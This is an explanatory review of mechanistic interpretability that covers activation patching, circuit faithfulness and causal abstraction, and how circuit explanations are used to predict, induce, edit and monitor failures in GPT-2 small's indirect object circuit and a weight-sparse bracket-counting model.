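# Using circuit explanations to predict, fool, edit and monitor models: what success shows

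## Circuit explanations and the ways they are put to use

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Much of the work aims to produce circuit explanations. A circuit explanation is a claim that a small part of a network follows a simple algorithm to produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or adding two numbers.

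A circuit explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong. Researchers can check it by experimenting on the network's internals or by trying to use it, for instance to predict the network's mistakes or to change its behaviour without retraining it. In defining the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) takes understanding how a network makes decisions to mean being able to apply knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or to reach some other practical goal.

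### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Two kinds of component write to it. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) consists of many simple units, or neurons, and transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the arithmetic is plain addition:

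stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can examine what any one component contributed to those scores, and remove or replace that contribution.

### What a circuit is and how researchers find one

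*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, meaning a selection of components and the connections that carry information between them. A circuit explanation adds an account of what each part computes.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example of a circuit, much simpler than real ones, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In the first layer, an attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". In the next layer, a single neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Nothing else in the network matters for this completion.

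Someone who did not know this circuit could look for it by ablation, which means replacing a component's output and checking whether the answer changes. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This is crude because zero has no special meaning for the later layers, which may never normally receive it. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another input, such as "World Peace", so that the later layers receive an ordinary value with "World" in place of "Nobel". If the model then stops answering "Prize", the head contributed to that answer.

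Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting a chosen component with the saved value, and compares the outputs. A sweep repeats this for every component of interest. Noising tests whether a component is necessary by copying its value from a run on a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt and checking whether the answer breaks. Denoising tests whether the component is sufficient by copying its clean value into the corrupted run and checking whether the answer is restored.

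Noising and denoising can give different results on the same circuit. Suppose the corrupted prompt replaces both "Nobel" and "Peace" with random words. Noising then identifies the head, the neuron and the initial vectors of both words, since damage to any of them breaks the answer. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone still leaves "Peace" missing. Noising, in turn, can miss redundant components. If either of two heads can perform the same function, noising one has no effect, so a researcher who noised only one head at a time would miss both. Language models contain such backups. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original component was still visible but looked less important than it was.

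Results also depend on the choice of prompts. With "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt, patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that respond to the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates components that respond to the language. Neither experiment supports claims about prompts unlike those tested.

Researchers often measure the change in output with the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores for two candidate answers (here perhaps "Prize" and "Treaty"). Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. Probabilities are harder to compare, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. But the logit difference can mislead too, because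 a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can lower the wrong answer's score and so look like an improvement.

Path patching changes the value sent along one connection, so that only one later component receives the changed value. A large model has too many connections to examine by hand, so ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) automates the search. It works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn and deletes those whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it may miss nonlinear effects.

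### Faithfulness and causal abstraction

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they can ablate everything outside it and see how closely the remainder reproduces the behaviour of the full model. This is the circuit's faithfulness. Suppose the full model favours "Prize" over "Treaty" by a logit difference of 5, the fully ablated model by 0, and the circuit alone by 4. The circuit has then recovered 80% of the behaviour. In general:

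faithfulness = (circuit alone − fully ablated model) ÷ (full model − fully ablated model)

The figure depends on the metric and the type of ablation. It can exceed 100%, because a circuit that omits heads that push the output away from the right answer may outperform the full model. The circuit's size also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda regard recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components as more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%. Barez and colleagues note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is also necessary, meaning that ablating it degrades the behaviour.

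A high score suggests that the circuit contains enough of the right components, but it does not test the account of what those components compute. Causal abstraction is a way to test that account. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if its variables correspond to parts of the network so that intervening on a variable gives results that match those of the corresponding change inside the network.

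Interchange interventions test this. For the Nobel circuit, the simple model might have one internal variable, "the previous word is Nobel", and one rule, which is to output "Prize" if the variable is true and the current word is "Peace". The explanation matches the variable to the attention head's output. If the base input is "World Peace" and the source input is "Nobel Committee", giving the variable its value from the source makes the simple model output "Prize". If the explanation is right, copying the head's output from the source run into the base run should make the network output "Prize" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the simple model's.

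Swaps can reveal errors that ordinary prompts do not. Suppose "Nobel" also reached the neuron by a second route. On ordinary prompts, the network would still agree with the simple model every time. But if a researcher copied the head's output from "World Peace" into a run on "Nobel Peace", the network would still produce "Prize", contrary to the simple model's prediction. Exact agreement under all interventions is a demanding standard for a large network, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate causal abstraction.

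### Four uses

Faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy are internal tests, which compare the explanation with the network, usually on the kind of prompt researchers used to develop the explanation. Downstream use means applying the explanation to a task other than describing the model, with its own measure of success. Four such tasks recur in the research, and the Nobel circuit can illustrate all four.

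One use of a circuit explanation is to predict failures. The attention head copies only the word immediately before "Peace", so someone who knows the circuit can predict that the model will fail to produce "Prize" when another word comes in between. The prediction is most useful if the researcher makes it before running the model, and if it is more accurate than a guess based on how unusual the prompt looks.

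The same knowledge can help someone build inputs that cause failures. The sentence "To Nobel peace meant little" puts "Nobel" and "peace" side by side where "prize" is the wrong continuation, but the circuit would favour "prize" anyway. The natural comparison is with sentences that someone has altered just as much without knowing the circuit.

Editing changes the model's behaviour by altering its internal computation. If the neuron raises the logit of "Prize", then rewriting its output to raise "Medal" instead should change the completion. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want such interventions to leave unrelated behaviours intact and to be competitive with ordinary methods such as prompting or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), not only with other interpretability techniques.

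Detecting anomalies means flagging outputs that arise for unusual reasons. If the model wrote "Prize" while the neuron was inactive, another mechanism would have to be responsible, and a monitor could flag the output even though the text looked normal.

All four uses need a matched control, which repeats the prediction or intervention with a random or rival set of components, keeping size and effort equal. Without one, a successful edit may show only that the chosen component affects the output, as many others might. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines among the field's weaknesses. They also warn that a mechanism can pass causal tests and still not give reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components may compensate for the change.

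### Two readings of success

When a use of an explanation succeeds and does better than its control, one reading is that the explanation is right about the causes that matter. On this reading, the edit to the neuron worked because the model combines "Nobel" and "Peace" there, as described in the explanation. Orgad and colleagues lean this way, arguing that real applications provide evidence that a finding reflects the model's actual behaviour and is not an artefact of the analysis.

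On the other reading, the explanation is a simplification that happens to support a useful intervention. The neuron may be one of several places where a change would have had the same effect, or the explanation may match the real mechanism only closely enough for this task. This reading remains possible partly because several different circuits can fit the same behaviour.

An explanation can be a simplification and still be a good one. Geiger and colleagues observe that a network's weights and activations already provide a complete causal account of it, but this account gives people no understanding of why the network behaves as it does. An intelligible account has to leave things out, and more detail can even mislead. In an example they take from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson"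 is more specific than "because the target was red", but it is a worse explanation, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

In their theory, a simple model leaves out detail by ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, or treating different values as the same. They illustrate this with a small network that outputs the larger of two numbers using three hidden units. The first unit computes how far the first number exceeds the second (or zero if it does not), the second computes how far the second number exceeds the first (or zero), and the third computes the sum of the two numbers. The output is half the total of the three units. For 3 and 5, the units hold 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. The simple model ignores the sum, merges the other two units into one variable, and keeps only whether the first number is at least as large as the second. If it is, the model outputs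 the first number, and otherwise the second, which is the rule a person would write.

The rule gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, but it discards the size of the gap between them, which matters under an interchange intervention. On the inputs 9 and 1, the first two units hold 8 and 0. Copying those values into the run on 3 and 5 makes the network output 8, while the rule, with its condition switched to "yes", gives 3. Anyone who intervenes on those two units therefore needs to know the size of the gap, even though the rule is enough to predict the network's ordinary outputs.

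## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small: planned failures and unexplained errors

One of the most studied circuit explanations describes how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, identifies an indirect object. For example, the model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed this detailed explanation in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their circuit correctly predicted one way to make the model fail, but it explains few of the mistakes the model makes on ordinary prompts.

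John, the giver, is named twice in the prompt, and Mary, the recipient, is named once. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, then compared the logits of the two names. Across 100,000 prompts, the recipient's name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. This comparison ignores every other word. The recipient's name received an average probability of only 49%, since the sentence could also continue with "the" or "her".

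### The algorithm and the heads

The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Find all the names in the text (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The circuit that does this has 26 attention heads. Each head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier position, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query.

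Three Duplicate Token heads attend from the giver's second mention to the first and output the first mention's position. Four Induction heads supply much the same information using the output of two Previous Token heads, which copy the name to the word after its first mention. The Induction heads then match the second mention against that copy.

The remaining heads act at the last word of the prompt, "to". Four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject, here the giver) attend to the giver's second mention, pick up the signal that this name is a repeat, and pass it into the queries of the Name Mover heads. The three Name Movers attend to earlier names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Because of the S-Inhibition signal, they attend mostly to the recipient.

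Wang and colleagues found these heads by path patching backwards from the output, using replacement values from sentences with three different names. To test whether the heads work as proposed, they simulated a Name Mover attending fully to a single name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-Inhibition heads turned out to send two signals. A position signal steers the Name Movers away from the place where the giver's name first occurs, whatever word is there. A token signal steers them away from the name itself, wherever it occurs. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in S-Inhibition outputs from sentences in which one signal or both pointed the wrong way. Let P be 1 when the position signal is intact and −1 when it is reversed. Let T be 1 when the token signal is intact, 0 when it comes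 from an unrelated name and −1 when it is reversed. The results then fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model then favoured the giver almost as strongly as it normally favours the recipient.

The circuit also includes two Negative Name Movers, which attend to names as the Name Movers do but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from being confidently wrong. Another eight heads, the Backup Name Movers, contribute mostly when the Name Movers are damaged. When the researchers ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying.

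The circuit alone reached 87% of the model's logit difference under mean ablation. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and the model to test whether the two still behaved alike. The circuit and model stayed similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst sets found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the model was using parts that the circuit lacks. The researchers left the MLP layers in place throughout and did not work out what those layers contribute.

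### Repeating both names

If the model discards the repeated name, repeating the recipient's name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between "John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a bottle of milk to". A reader would still answer "Mary". The model gave the giver's name a higher probability than the recipient's on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones, and the logit difference (recipient minus giver) fell from 3.55 to 1.23.

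The control prompts used the same inserted sentences, but with the giver's name instead of the recipient's, as in "John had a good day". The model erred on only 0.4% of these prompts, and its logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64. The errors therefore depend on whose name is repeated, as the circuit implies, and are not caused by the extra sentence, the longer prompt or the presence of one more name.

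The control does not show that finding these prompts required the circuit. Someone who guessed that the model avoids frequently mentioned names would have written the same sentences. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the prompts without the circuit, given enough effort, and they did not compare them with prompts altered by a person who had not seen the circuit.

The forecast also covered only the direction of the effect. Taken literally, the algorithm discards both names and leaves nothing to output, which would suggest near-chance accuracy. The model still favoured the right name on more than three quarters of the prompts. The S-Inhibition heads attended to the recipient's second mention as well as the giver's, which they had not done on the sentences the researchers used to develop their account.

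In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the isolated circuit on 200 prompts that mention the recipient twice and 200 that mention the recipient three times. As mentions of the recipient increased from one to three, the full model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 and then to 1.23, while the isolated circuit's was 3.12, 2.72 and 3.17. The extra mentions barely hurt the circuit's performance, even though its algorithm implies that it should fail on these prompts.

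Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. On ordinary prompts, only the giver's second mention has an important path into the Duplicate Token heads, so the published circuit keeps that path and cuts the others. On the new prompts, this removes the recipient's repetition before any head can respond to it, so the isolated circuit can only suppress the giver, which happens to be correct. When the researchers restored ten connections from the recipient's second mention, without adding any heads, the circuit's logit difference dropped to 1.62, much closer to the model's 2.12.

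Anyone using the isolated circuit to forecast the model's behaviour would have expected almost no trouble. The successful forecast came from extending the description of what the heads do to a case in which two names recur, so it supports that description more than the exact list of connections. The description is still incomplete, because the model did better when the recipient's name came first in the sentence, and the three-step algorithm does not account for name order. Nainani and colleagues link this effect to a Previous Token head that favours whichever name appears first.

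### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit goes wrong

A circuit can also diverge from its model on sentences that the model handles well. To find the worst such cases, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the circuit's output probabilities with the model's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The paper scored all one million pairings of 1,000 test sentences with 1,000 donor sentences for the resample ablation.

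The divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The worst pair included the test sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them". The outputs diverged partly because the donor sentences could mention a different place and object from the test sentence. In earlier tests of the circuit, the place and object had matched.

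When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso required them to match, the average fell to 0.59, so the circuit usually followed the model well. The worst case still reached 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In the ten worst pairs they list, the model predicts the recipient and the circuit confidently predicts the giver. In three of the ten, the giver's name also occurs in the donor sentence, so the ablation itself may have introduced that name. A GPT-2 small circuit for completing year ranges such as "from the year 1694 to 16" did much better in the worst case, never diverging by more than 0.60 with matched donors.

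The indirect object circuit did worst on sentences that look ordinary, though many of them involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate otherwise inactive parts of the model outside the circuit. This is a guess, since they did not trace those parts, their prompts used only eight objects, and the worst sentences often involved a basketball too.

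Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, also found that the object matters. In their test of 300 prompts, GPT-2 small failed on 93.3% of those in which someone gives "the keys" and 7.5% of the rest. They let the model continue freely and counted any word other than the recipient's name as a failure, so these rates are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' error rates. The cause is also unknown. They identified an internal feature that was active almost exclusively on the "keys" prompts, but when they removed it, accuracy on those prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

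The circuit also varies with sentence structure. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, and the circuits clustered by how the prompt was built.

### Scoring correct answers and errors separately

The misleading prompts were built to cause errors, but GPT-2 small also makes errors on ordinary ones. Because these are rare, a circuit can miss nearly all of them and still have an excellent average score. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore split the comparison in two:

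- correct agreement = the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit gives the same answer
- error agreement = the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

In this task, the answer is whichever of the two names has the higher logit, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's errors has given the right answer.

In a pool of 100,000 ordinary prompts, the model made 884 errors. A rule that always named the recipient would agree with the model on 99.1% of the pool and reproduce none of its errors. The three-step algorithm is such a rule, because exactly one name recurs in each ordinary prompt. Any errors the circuit does reproduce must therefore come from ways its heads depart from the algorithm.

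Zhang and colleagues scored four kinds of circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. One was the published circuit of 26 heads. The others came from three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. EAP-IG refines edge attribution patching by averaging its estimates over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. Edge Pruning trains a gate on each connection and keeps the connections that matter. In the table below, the gap is agreement on correctly answered prompts minus agreement on errors, in percentage points.

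| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness (mean ablation) | Error agreement (mean) | Gap (mean) | Error agreement (resample) | Gap (resample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% | 84.3 | 40.6% | 50.5 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 11.8% | 85.5 | 24.8% | 66.8 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 41.7% | 57.4 | 51.4% | 46.4 |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 11.4% | 86.9 | 17.6% | 76.0 |

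Under mean ablation, the circuits reproduced 97.3 to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors, while a coin toss would have reproduced about half. The published circuit recovers 95.6% of the model's performance by the usual faithfulness formula, but it gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts the model gets wrong.

The way the automated methods search for circuits does not obviously explain this. All three look for circuits that match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts the model gets wrong, and none specifically rewards the right answer. Resample ablation narrows the gap, but partly by lowering correct agreement, which falls to 91.2% for the published circuit.

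Narrow margins partly explain why circuits on this task reproduce the model's errors less often than its correct answers, but they explain only a small part of the gap for the published circuit. When the model barely prefers one answer, a slight difference between circuit and model would flip it. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers that the model had given by nearly the same margin, to within 0.1 of a logit. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors. On the matched prompts, the published circuit under mean ablation still reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. A gap remained for all four circuits under each of three kinds of ablation, although it shrank to 21.6 points for the EAP-IG circuit under resample ablation.

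On other tasks they account for more. Zhang and colleagues ran the same check on multiple-choice science questions with larger models. One Llama circuit kept 2% of the model's connections, and its agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% on the matched prompts, below its 54.9% agreement on errors. Some circuits don't favour correct answers even before matching. In a small model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

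The rarity of errors during the search does not fully explain the gap either. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the indirect object task, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Restoring what the circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues then searched for components missing from the published circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each one an attention head acting at a particular position in the prompt. The search rewarded error agreement, penalised any drop in correct agreement beyond half a percentage point, and penalised each addition. It selected 63 additions. They then tested the extended circuit, without further changes, on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong.

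Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers. On a further sample of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the search had allowed.

Adding heads brings any circuit closer to the full model, so some improvement was expected. To measure how much, Zhang and colleagues built random extensions with the same structure. These reached error agreements of 17.3 to 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%, so size alone cannot explain the result. The comparison is not fully matched, because the random extensions were not chosen by a search. Testing on new prompts partly offsets this, since an extension that fit only the training errors would have done badly there.

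A second control tested whether the extension only biases the circuit towards the giver's name, without distinguishing the prompts on which the model errs. Zhang and colleagues added a constant to the giver's logit in the original circuit and chose its size so that correct agreement matched the extension's. Error agreement reached only 20.4%, so a uniform bias reproduces few of the model's errors.

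The same figures can be used to estimate how well a monitor would forecast errors if it raised an alarm whenever the circuit's output was the giver's name. On the 26,000 prompts, about 16% of the alarms would have coincided with a real error with the original circuit, and about 38% with the extension. Most of the extension's alarms would still have been false, but 38% is far above the model's error rate of 0.9%.

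Under resample ablation, the extension also raised error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%. But it adds more than twice as many parts as the original circuit had, and Zhang and colleagues did not replace the three-step algorithm with an equally simple description of the whole.

### Two omitted computations

They did trace how the additions produce wrong answers, using the 137 newly reproduced errors. One computation involves the object, such as "bone" in "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". Some of the restored heads carry information from the object's position, which changes how the S-Inhibition heads read the giver's second mention. This alters the queries the Name Movers receive, so they attend more to the giver and copy the wrong name.

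To check this route, Zhang and colleagues took the changed S-Inhibition signal from the extended circuit and patched it into the Name Mover queries of the original circuit. This patch alone made the original circuit choose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

They also tested the object's effect by running each prompt with its object changed to "snack". They then ran the original prompt, replacing only what the added heads retrieve from the object's position with the result from the "snack" run. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the substitution while holding the S-Inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-Inhibition heads, but some takes other routes. The test does not identify which property of a bone makes the difference.

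The other computation happens at the recipient's name, where the original circuit omits the work of five first-layer heads. Together with later MLP layers, these heads change the keys that the Name Movers use to find the name. In one example, the ordinary Name Movers retrieve "Katie" less and the Negative Name Movers retrieve it more. Both changes push the model towards "Vanessa", the giver. Patching only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching keys at any other position reproduced none.

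The object's role fits with uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's examples involving kisses and necklaces, although there the model was right and the circuit wrong, the reverse of what happened here. In both cases, the object influences the model's choice through parts that the circuit omits. Wang and colleagues had no strong reason to include those parts, since the model names the recipient on more than 99% of ordinary prompts, whatever the object is.

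This is also why knowing the circuit was enough to predict the failures on misleading prompts but not most of the natural ones. The algorithm depends on only one name being repeated, so we can expect trouble when the recipient's name is repeated too. On ordinary prompts only one name is repeated, and the errors come from influences such as the object, which were deliberately left out of the algorithm.

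Zhang and colleagues regard error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit explanation, since a circuit might make the same mistakes as the model through a different mechanism. Their detailed analysis covers one published circuit and one extension of it, and they do not claim that the same two computations explain errors in other circuits or tasks. They traced both computations on errors they had already observed, rather than choosing objects and names that would make the model fail, as Wang and colleagues had done with repeated names.

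## Bracket counting in a weight-sparse transformer: failures predicted from the algorithm

Researchers could predict from the indirect object circuit that repeating a second name would cause errors, but not how many. A more precise prediction requires knowing what quantities the model computes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, described these quantities for a small model that closes brackets in Python code. They used this description to predict two ways of fooling the model, and both worked.

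### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every channel of the residual stream, which is a vector with one number per channel. A concept can be spread over many neurons, each of which may also help represent other concepts. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the weights to be zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections and makes the model less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

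Training starts with a dense model. After every update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of the models have 8 layers and process at most 256 tokens at a time. They were trained on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models.

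The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. It keeps or deletes nodes, which are much smaller than the attention heads of the indirect object circuit. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

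The pruning algorithm learns an on-off switch for each node, balancing low task error against keeping few nodes. It replaces each deleted node's activation with its average over the training text (mean ablation). The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about as well. Performance on the tasks collapsed when the researchers ablated the circuit and left everything else in place.

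### The bracket circuit

Python encloses a list in square brackets. A flat list of numbers ends with one closing bracket. A nested list, whose items are themselves lists, ends with two, one for the last inner list and one for the outer list. The model has a single token for the double bracket, so it must choose between that token and the single bracket. Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that it does so in three steps:

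1. **Detect.** The open bracket token writes to three channels of the residual stream. A head in layer 2 combines them into one "open bracket detector", which is active at each open bracket.
2. **Average.** This head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so all positions match equally well. The head therefore averages the detector over every token so far and writes the result to one channel, number 1249.
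3. **Threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses that average as its query. If the average is high enough, the head writes a "nested list" signal that makes the model choose the double bracket. Otherwise it writes almost nothing, and the model chooses the single one.

Apart from a scale factor, the quantity in channel 1249 is:

average = open brackets so far ÷ tokens so far

The threshold comes from an attention sink, a learned extra term that takes up attention without adding anything to the head's output:

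share of attention on a token = exp(its match) ÷ (exp(sink) + sum of exp(match) over all tokens)

The head produces its signal when the match scores are far above the sink's score, because the attention then goes to the tokens. When they are far below it, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head outputs almost nothing. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

The following numbers are invented, including the threshold of 0.15, but they show how the algorithm can go wrong.

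| Prompt | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | single | single |
| Nested list | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | double | double |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | single | double |
| Flat list after a comment with an open bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | double | single |

No other threshold would solve the problem. The threshold must be above 1 ÷ (length of the shortest prompt) to get every flat list right, and below 2 ÷ (length of the longest prompt) to get every nested list right. Both conditions can hold only if the longest prompt is less than twice as long as the shortest. The algorithm can therefore do well on prompts of similar length and still fail on longer ones.

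Averaging is a standard way for a transformer to track brackets. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a network that checks whether brackets balance by using uniform attention to compute their running balance divided by the number of tokens. The division doesn't affect this check, because zero stays zero and negative balances stay negative, but it matters when a model has to distinguish a depth of one from a depth of two.

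*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes a hand-written algorithm that also starts with an average, which equals the depth divided by the position. An MLP layer then converts this average into a representation of the depth itself. The weight-sparse model's circuit has no such conversion, so its decision still depends on length.

### Distractors and dilution

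Gao and colleagues predicted that an unmatched open bracket before a flat list would raise the average and make the model close the list twice. In their example, a code comment reads "Don't get distracted:" and ends with an open bracket. The next line begins a flat list of five numbers, and the model closes it with a double bracket.

They report this as a demonstration, without a success rate. A good control would be the same comment without the bracket, since a strange comment might disrupt the model for other reasons. Their account also seems to imply a failure they didn't test. They describe detecting open brackets but mention no step that subtracts closed ones, so a complete list earlier in the code should also cause errors. The hand-written algorithm avoids this by giving closing brackets a negative value.

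The other prediction concerns an effect called context dilution. In a long nested list, the two open brackets make up a smaller share of the tokens, so the average should fall below the threshold and the model should choose the single bracket. The full model did this, not only the pruned circuit.

Gao and colleagues plot the result for lists of up to about 70 elements. The probability of the right answer ranges from roughly 0.8 down to 0.2, and the activation of channel 1249 from roughly 0.28 down to 0.10. If the list were the only text in the context, going from 10 elements to 70 would cut the average about sevenfold. The activation falls less than threefold, which would make sense if the prompts contain a lot of other code.

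This is a more demanding test than the repeated names in the indirect object task, because the account predicts the direction of each error: too many brackets after a distractor and too few in a long list. It also predicts that a particular internal quantity will fall as the errors appear, and that quantity fell. But this evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to take a long nested list on which the model fails, raise channel 1249 to its value on a short list, and see whether the double bracket returns. The researchers used activation patching to check their descriptions of individual nodes, but they do not report this experiment.

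The result also doesn't show that anyone needed the circuit to find the failure, since people routinely test models on longer inputs. Long flat lists would have been a useful comparison. If the failure comes from averaging, the model should keep closing them correctly, because the average only moves further below the threshold, whereas general trouble with long lists should affect both flat and nested lists.

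### Why dense models fail too

In a later version of the paper, Gao and colleagues added that long lists also fool dense models of similar capability. They conclude that the weakness is not peculiar to weight-sparse models. That conclusion follows, but the result can be explained in two ways.

One explanation is that the dense models use the same algorithm. This is plausible, since uniform attention is a simple way to count brackets, and *The Transformer Cookbook* says that transformers trained on data learn to simulate its version. The other explanation is that long nested lists are hard for any small model, for instance because they are rare in the training code or the open brackets are so far back. In that case, two models can fail on the same inputs for different reasons.

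Gao and colleagues offer some general evidence that sparse and dense models are alike. The tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict are largely the same ones that are hard for dense models, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random initializations. This is consistent with a shared algorithm, but equally consistent with some tokens being hard for any model to predict.

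In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied errors in closing parentheses in dense language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that many attention heads and neurons make independent predictions. Some are right across a wide range of inputs, others often promote the wrong token, and errors occur when the unreliable ones dominate. Their correction method raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% in some models without harming general coding ability. This shows that bracket errors in a dense model can have a cause other than one diluted count, but it does not rule out averaging in Gao and colleagues' dense model, because the task and models differ.

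Testing the dense models on a short nested list placed after a long comment with no brackets would help distinguish between the explanations. If the model averages over the whole context, the comment should dilute the count just as a long list does. If the difficulty comes from long lists themselves, the model should still handle the short list correctly.

The other is to add distractor brackets before a long nested list. In the invented example, the long list has 2 open brackets in 20 tokens. A four-token comment containing two more would raise the average to 4 ÷ 24, or about 0.17, back above the threshold. If the model averages, the misleading comment should therefore correct its answer. If long lists are simply hard for the model, there is no reason to expect this.

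Even then, a dense model might count brackets in some other way that also depends on length. The decisive experiment would be to look inside the model for a signal that falls as the context grows, restore it to its level in short lists, and check whether the model then answers correctly. The control would be an equally large change in a random direction. Gao and colleagues report none of these tests on dense models.

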